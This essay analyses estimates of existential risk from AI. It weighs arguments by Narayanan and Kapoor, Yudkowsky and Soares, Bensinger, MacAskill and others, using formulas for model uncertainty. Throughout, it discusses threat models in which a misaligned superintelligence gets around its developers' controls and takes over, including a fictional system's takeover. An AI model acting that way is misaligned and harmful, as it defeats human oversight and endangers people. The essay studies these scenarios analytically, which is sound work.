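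Finally, people correct course when a technology causes harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, give examples from computer security. Worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves over the internet, did billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded with better browsers, faster fixes and rewards for people who reported flaws. Automated tools have been better than humans at finding flaws for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers even though anyone could download them. Kapoor and Narayanan use these cases to argue for stronger defences, not to estimate the chance of extinction.

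They also admit that the transitions were "not smooth or painless". Teenagers took down some of the biggest shopping sites and search engines before the defences caught up. People could learn from those attacks because they survived them, so the record supports a low f only if AI systems cause smaller disasters first and people can still act on the warning. The fallback estimate also applies to a world where the argument for safety has already failed. If it failed because a system got around its developers' controls, later corrections are less likely to work too.

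Reasoning from base rates has failed before. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Alexander co-wrote, discusses a column Cowen wrote on 3 March 2020 about how fast the new coronavirus would spread. He described "growthers", who extended the exponential curve, and "base-raters", who thought the very bad scenarios unlikely even if they couldn't say exactly why. Cowen didn't choose between them, though he wrote that his concerns were rising, and the growthers turned out to be right. One case proves little, and the AI Futures Project also mentions a false alarm, the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. But base-raters in 2020 at least had earlier pandemics to draw on.

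The case for a low f is therefore another argument that could be wrong. Suppose it supports an f of 0.1% if it is sound, and that a person would go up to 5% if it weren't. With a 10% chance of failure, the fallback estimate becomes

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.6%

and with a 50% chance of failure it becomes about 2.6%. For someone whose argument for safety is 90% reliable, the floor then rises from 0.01% to between 0.06% and 0.26%. These are still low numbers, and someone who cares only about extinction could defend lower ones. But for catastrophe in the broader sense, a fallback estimate of around 1% is much easier to justify than 0.1%.

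### Probabilities too unreliable to guide policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) also starts from uncertainty, but it concludes that governments shouldn't use anyone's estimate of the risk, not that the risk is low.

They think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is to count similar cases, as car insurers do, but nothing resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how people would lose control of a superintelligence. The third is to ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's track record.

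Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to explain why past forecasts can't show who is good at judging rare events. One forecaster always knows the true probability. Another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster who hugely exaggerates small risks could therefore have an excellent record.

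They agree that forecasters should allow for errors in their own assessments, but point out that no model can supply the numbers this requires, 1 − r and f in the formula, so anyone who uses it is partly guessing. They're right, and this is a good reason to distrust an all-things-considered estimate with two decimal places. But that doesn't justify skipping the correction, because taking a model estimate at face value amounts to guessing that r is 100%.

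*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* largely agrees about the state of the field. Policymakers find it hard to use analysts' work to set limits on risk or choose between policies, because analysts still dispute both the scenarios and the numbers that go into them.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that help "even if the risk is negligible". Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, asked whether uncertainty doesn't apply in both directions. If nobody knows how large the risk is, policies should presumably also help if it is high.

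He has a point. Fire insurance isn't worth buying if the risk of fire is negligible, so a homeowner who followed their rule would never buy any. Similarly, a restriction that would halve the chance of catastrophe, but whose drawbacks are as bad as a 1% chance of catastrophe, is worth having if the risk is above 2%. Somebody who agrees with those figures but rejects the restriction because of its drawbacks is treating the risk as less than 2%, even if they never state an estimate.

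Narayanan and Kapoor have two replies that don't depend on the risk being small. The first is that a democratic government can't legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so only those who want restrictions have to justify their risk estimates. This burden of proof applies to laws rather than beliefs, so it avoids Alexander's objection. But a government that follows this principle will sometimes fail to act on a real danger that is hard to demonstrate.

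The other reply is that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. Someone can make that claim without estimating the overall risk, just as a person can know that seat belts save lives without knowing how many drivers crash. Another commenter noted that policymakers need to know what a policy would change, which they can't learn from P(doom) alone. But Englander asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident about the effect of restrictions if the subject is as uncertain as they say. Supporters of restrictions can equally justifiably claim that restrictions would reduce the risk, and the two sides would then have to argue about how AI works.

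In their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and say they haven't tried to quantify probabilities. The median outcome can be good even if the chance of catastrophe is 40%, so it doesn't settle how much precaution to take. According to the summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. How much weight that warning deserves depends on how likely AI is to turn out that way.

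The 2025 paper also calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Its example is the asteroid YR4, to which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war, which the paper doesn't count as speculative, is hardly easier to estimate. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. Astronomers also took the 2% seriously enough to keep measuring, so the asteroid example fits poorly with setting speculative risks aside. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept this, since the same paper makes reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy.

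In their 2026 essay, they accept that precaution is sometimes right, but say it needs a stronger justification when it restricts companies that haven't caused the harm or when a president imposes it by decree. They would rather governments invested in resilience, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals, schools and power companies find flaws in their software. They argue that limiting access to AI systems would gain only a few months, because AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium and competitors catch up quickly.

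This is a good case for resilience, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of extinction, because better hospital software is useful regardless. But the essay is about people misusing AI, and secure hospitals would do less to stop a system that was trying to take control from everyone. Governments can also combine resilience with restrictions. A government that had already paid for better defences would still have to decide whether a restriction was worth adding, which would require some idea of how large the remaining danger was.

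## The claim that uncertainty favours catastrophe

Pessimists also argue from ignorance, but they reach the opposite conclusion from Cowen's. They say that if nobody knows how to steer a superintelligence, people should expect disaster, even if the details of any particular theory of doom are wrong. This amounts to arguing for a high fallback estimate, f. If f is high, the overall estimate can stay near certainty despite a realistic chance that the risk model is wrong. For example, with a 90% reliable model and an f of 90%, the overall estimate can be as high as 99%.

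### The small target

In a footnote to his reply to Bentham's Bulldog, Harms writes that making an AI system safe means trying to locate "a small region in a near-infinite-dimensional space". Roughly, each dimension is something the system could care about, and few combinations are compatible with human survival. Developers who don't know how to give a system one of those combinations will probably fail, just as an archer who can't aim will probably miss a small target.

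Yudkowsky reasons in a similar way. A commenter on *Eliezer on the Lunar Society podcast*, a forum post about one of his interviews, highlights his advice that people without a detailed model should work out what space they should have a maximum-entropy distribution over. A maximum-entropy distribution is the one that assumes least, and it gives every outcome on a list the same probability. The value of f then depends almost entirely on which list is chosen. If the list is "humanity survives" and "humanity doesn't", f is 50%. If it contains every possible arrangement of the atoms in the solar system, hardly any of which include living people, f is practically 100%.

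Yudkowsky rejects the short list, pointing out that a lottery ticket either wins or loses but doesn't have an even chance of winning. He's right, but the long list also gives wrong answers. Hardly any of the possible arrangements of atoms include living people, so someone who used that list in 1900 would have been practically certain that everyone would be dead by 1901. They would have been wrong because the world of 1901 developed from the world of 1900 and wasn't drawn at random from the list.

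Developers will have trained any superintelligence, so it won't be a random draw from all possible systems. Nearly all strings of a thousand letters are gibberish, yet language models write readable sentences almost every time. The argument that uncertainty favours catastrophe therefore works only if both an AI system's goals are close to an arbitrary pick from a huge range and training doesn't steer that pick toward goals people can live with.

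Pessimists have a case for the second premise. Harms quotes an example from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which developers train an AI system to paint a barn red. The system might come to care about red barns, or it might come to like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours. Any of these motives would produce the same red barn, so training would reward them equally, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a system with more options. The book makes the same point with evolution, which favoured humans who survived and reproduced but left them with a taste for ice cream.

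*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is far more natural to assume a system will prefer what its developers trained it to do than something vastly different and more harmful. Evolution is also an imperfect comparison for AI training. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) points out that no engineer could pause evolution, check how it was going and add clever test cases. Even the largely favourable *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (the initials stand for the book's title) mentions differences between the two that Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss.

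Harms sees some hope in developers' foresight, but he doubts they can prepare a system for things nobody has invented yet. He imagines a person who uploads their mind to a computer and edits it until they want nothing except to work as an accountant. Almost nothing in a language model's training concerns how to treat such a being, just as nothing in our ancestors' environment prepared them for condoms.

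This is a good reason to expect an AI system to differ from humans in some of its values, but a weaker reason to expect it to kill everyone. Very few sets of goals match human values in every detail. But Bensinger, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, and quotes Yudkowsky asking only for good reason to believe that a powerful system "will not kill literally everyone". Many more sets of goals would meet that standard, although fewer of them would also leave humans in control.

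### Using the same premises twice

Even if both premises are plausible, they can't raise the ceiling much, because they belong to the risk model that is already in doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares expect catastrophe largely because they think training gives AI systems strange goals. The fallback estimate applies only if their model is wrong, and one of the most likely errors in it is that training produces the intended goals more reliably than they think.

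Kraus lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The risk model could fail on any of them. If alignment is fairly easy, the second premise is false. If a misaligned system would lose, both premises may be true, but missing the target doesn't lead to catastrophe. If early scares lead people to stop and find better methods, they may learn to hit the target in time. The small target keeps f high only if the risk model fails in a way that leaves the danger in place, for instance because Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about how an AI system would take over but right that it would.

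Suppose a person thinks that 30% of the ways for the risk model to fail are like that, and would still put catastrophe at 90% in those cases but at 5% in the others. Then

f = 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5% ≈ 30%

and the ceiling for a risk model with 90% reliability is 93%. To get f up to 90%, this person would have to be certain that any failure would leave the danger intact.

The argument works better against low estimates. If an optimist is wrong to rely on training to make AI safe, then training presumably doesn't aim well, and the small target becomes a real worry. So the argument can justify a higher minimum for an optimist's estimate, but it gives little reason to raise the maximum for a pessimist's.

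Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false*, defends a high f more directly. He believes that everyone would die even if more than 95% of the book's specific arguments were wrong. His reason is that people would have to solve many hard, varied and independent problems at once and under time pressure, so a single unsolved one could be fatal. If there were 100 such problems and each had only a 5% chance of killing everyone, the total risk would be

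1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

This is a stage estimate in reverse, and it has the same weakness. If AI systems are generally easier to align than Kendiukhov thinks, many of the problems he describes become easier together. Someone who gives that a 40% chance, and puts the risk at 5% in that case and 99.4% otherwise, ends up with an overall risk of about 62%.

### Dangers nobody has thought of

Bentham's Bulldog doubts the story of an AI takeover because it depends on many assumptions. Harms replies that the story in which humans stay in power does too, and that nobody should expect to have listed everything that could prevent that outcome. This is a fair objection to a very low estimate of the risk.

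But surprises can also prevent a catastrophe. A war or a pandemic could interrupt the supply of advanced chips and give researchers more time, or someone could find a way of controlling AI systems that nobody has imagined yet. An AI system attempting a takeover would also meet surprises. Kraus notes that Sable, the fictional system whose takeover fills three chapters of the book, has to overcome a series of obstacles, and that better security at AI companies and biology laboratories could have stopped it at several points.

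Let d be the chance that something unforeseen turns survival into catastrophe, and s the chance that something unforeseen turns catastrophe into survival. An estimate P that ignored both should become

P(1 − s) + (1 − P)d

| Estimate before allowing for surprises | d = 10%, s = 10% | d = 10%, s = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 12.1% | 12.3% |
| 30% | 34% | 36.4% |
| 95% | 86% | 93.6% |
| 99.5% | 89.6% | 97.6% |

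This is the usual weighted average, with d + s as the chance of failure and d / (d + s) as the fallback estimate. Allowing for surprises raises any estimate below that fraction and lowers any estimate above it. Even if unforeseen dangers are five times as likely as unforeseen rescues, as in the last column, allowing for both lowers an estimate of 95%. It would raise that estimate only if the dangers were more than 19 times as likely as the rescues.

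Two considerations suggest that d is larger than s. First, a rocket flies only if thousands of parts work, so surprises usually make it crash. Harms sees alignment this way and compares it to computer security, where every part has to hold against an adversary. Second, extinction is permanent, so a late surprise can cause it but can't undo it. On the other hand, a takeover may be easier to disrupt than alignment, in which case most surprises would help people. Someone who doesn't know which view is right has no grounds for a ratio of 19 to one.

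### Averaging in other people's estimates

Bentham's Bulldog gives a reason for worry that needs only arithmetic. Suppose someone at 1% comes to think that there is a 90% chance that 1% is the right number, a 2% chance that 30% is right, and an 8% chance that 0% is right. Their new estimate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% + 0.08 × 0% = 1.5%

The person's probability has gone up by half, although they gave the lower estimate four times as much weight as the higher one. He concludes that high and low estimates don't affect a person's probability equally.

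Now start at 99%, and give a 2% weight to 70% and an 8% weight to 100%:

0.9 × 99% + 0.02 × 70% + 0.08 × 100% = 98.5%

Model uncertainty lowers a very high estimate of catastrophe by as much as it raises an equally extreme low one. The direction of the change depends on the starting estimate, not on anything about AI. An estimate of 1% can be too high by at most one percentage point, but it can be too low by as many as 99. Someone at 1% who gives 2% weight to the possibility that the correct figure is 30% would have to give 58% weight to zero to stay at 1%. Similarly, someone at 99% who gives 2% weight to 70% would have to give 58% weight to 100% to stay at 99%.

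The effect can be large when real people disagree. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate is 2.6% and Yudkowsky's is 95%. If each gave the other's estimate a 10% weight, Bentham's Bulldog's would rise to 11.8% and Yudkowsky's would fall to 85.8%, a shift of about nine points each.

In practice, Bentham's Bulldog is wary of moving his estimate far. He says that deferring to worried people would have served him badly on other existential risks, and that people with high estimates of AI risk tend to hold unusual views on many subjects. This is a reasonable way to argue about how much weight their views deserve, and Yudkowsky could argue in the same way for giving optimists little weight. But anyone who uses averaging to raise a 1% estimate has to accept that it also lowers a 99% estimate.

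### When a small chance is enough

People can also favour drastic action without thinking catastrophe is likely. Kendiukhov writes that extraordinary precautions require only a non-negligible chance of doom and enormous stakes, not a 99% chance. Kraus, who thinks Yudkowsky is too sure of doom, still says that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

Bensinger tries to derive such a chance from uncertainty alone. In a reply to the philosopher Will MacAskill's short, critical review of the book, he lists the assumptions he thinks MacAskill is making. These include that researchers can work out alignment with the help of weaker AI systems, that progress will be gradual enough to leave them time, and that even the least careful companies will behave responsibly. Bensinger thinks it is hard to be more than 90% confident that all of the assumptions are true, and concludes that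 racing to build superintelligence has at least a 10% chance of bringing the world to ruin.

That conclusion treats the chance that an assumption is false as the chance of ruin, which is right only if f is 100%. Bensinger believes MacAskill would expect the plan to fail if any one of these assumptions were false, but MacAskill says he doesn't hold several of the views on the list.

Bensinger compares the situation to putting your family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. Anyone would stop them from boarding. If it were the only plane out of a war zone, people might board, but they would be desperate for a better way out. The second case adds the danger of staying behind. As in Mowshowitz's example of America and China, that danger can determine whether going ahead is the right choice, but it doesn't change the chance of a crash.

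A small chance of catastrophe can therefore justify strong action, but it doesn't determine which action to take. MacAskill describes the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, such as 1–40%, and elsewhere he has estimated it at 1–10%. He wants an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many measures that each help a bit, including ways to slow AI development at the most dangerous stage. He worries that campaigning for a total ban could distract people from easier gains or concentrate AI development in too few hands. Kendiukhov would rather shut everything down, and even if the two agreed exactly on the risk, they could still disagree about what a ban would do.

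None of this is evidence that catastrophe is likely. Someone who takes an umbrella because there is a 20% chance of rain has no reason to raise that estimate. MacAskill makes the same complaint about Bensinger's reply, pointing out that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin.

### Whether the book's authors are overconfident

Yudkowsky and Soares claim, in a passage Kraus quotes, that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Several reviewers thought the book didn't justify such confidence. Collier complains in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure that all the safety work people might do before superintelligence, including work done with the help of AI systems,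 will be insufficient. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, says Yudkowsky and Soares could have stressed weaker claims that matter more for decisions, but chose a much stronger one that they fail to justify.

Harms answers that the book argues that everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. He thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake, because no single book on a controversial subject should leave anyone extremely confident. He says that if the evidence is inconclusive, that is a problem with the reader's evidence, not with the idea.

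This is right, because a claim can be true before anyone has proved it, and a reviewer who finds gaps in the argument hasn't shown that superintelligence would be safe. Shariatmadari (2025) likewise observes in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger, "and still be right". But stating something flatly conveys confidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the disaster "horribly straightforward". Reviewers can fairly ask whether the book's arguments justify that confidence, and Harms more or less concedes that they don't for a reader with nothing else to go on. His reply is a good reason not to dismiss the thesis hastily, but it doesn't support an estimate of 95%.

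Some of the confidence may come from the wording. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the "it" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* means a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. On that reading, the title is close to true by definition, and it is easy to be 99% sure of it. But it remains uncertain whether a company that builds a superintelligence will build that kind. If the chance of that is 40%, the risk from building superintelligence is about 40%. Collier objects that this definition contains many hidden assumptions.

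Harms also says that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are pessimistic because they have tried hard for years to find a solution and failed. Their failure is evidence that no solution is within reach, and its strength depends on how likely they were to find one if it was. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a solution is within reach. If Yudkowsky and his colleagues had a 30% chance of finding it, their failure raises the chance that none is within reach from 50% to only 59%. If they had a 90% chance, it rises to 91%. Reaching 99% would require a 99% chance that they would have found it. That is a very high chance for a small group, especially since the large language models they now worry about are less than ten years old. Christiano has also worked on alignment for years without solving it, and in 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%.

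Past failures are also weak evidence about whether AI systems could help solve the problem. Bensinger expects that slightly superhuman systems would be stumped, work against their developers, lead them confidently in the wrong direction, or visibly get nowhere. Kraus finds it hard to rule out that systems in the near future will have useful ideas while being safe enough to work with. A commenter who disagreed with MacAskill reversed his question and asked why anyone should be confident that such work will be sufficient. On present evidence, nobody should be confident of that, but someone who is unsure whether the work will be enough has no reason to put the probability of catastrophe near 0% or near 100%.

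Harms adds that Bentham's Bulldog knows almost nothing about the experiences that made the authors so pessimistic. That may be true, but it applies to nearly every reader. Anyone who can't examine those experiences has to treat the authors' confidence as testimony and weigh it by the authors' track record, which includes Yudkowsky's failed forecast about nanotechnology.

His remaining reply is that the critics may be the more confident side. Bentham's Bulldog's numbers imply a 2.9% chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence, or odds of about 34 to one against. That is more confident than a 95% estimate, which is 19 to one in favour. But Harms guesses that Yudkowsky's figure is around 99%, assuming no breakthrough in alignment, while noting that Yudkowsky dislikes giving such numbers because his have been so unstable. At 99 to one, Yudkowsky is more confident than Bentham's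 Bulldog, and at the 199 to one he gave the New York Times, he is much more confident.

A commenter on Harms's post prefers to use "confident" to mean how sure people are of their percentage. By that standard, Bentham's Bulldog is the less confident of the two, because he admits to a lot of uncertainty. He may well be more willing to change his mind, but he still puts the odds that humanity survives superintelligence at 34 to one, and he needs good reasons for that. Harms's comparison is a useful answer to anyone who thinks that 95% is arrogant and 3% is modest. It doesn't show that 95% is right, because both sides could be overconfident, and Harms himself says it is fair to criticise Yudkowsky for overconfidence.

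Harms also says that anybody who puts the risk from building superintelligence below 5% is either overconfident or uninformed. Model uncertainty alone doesn't justify that rule for everyone. If an optimist's argument is 90% reliable, their fallback estimate has to be 50% to produce a floor of 5%. Bentham's Bulldog gives ordinary training a 30% chance of failing to make AI safe, and if it fails, the later protections he expects still leave a 9.6% chance of catastrophe. To reach Harms's 5%, he would have to raise the 30% to about 52%, or trust the later protections less.
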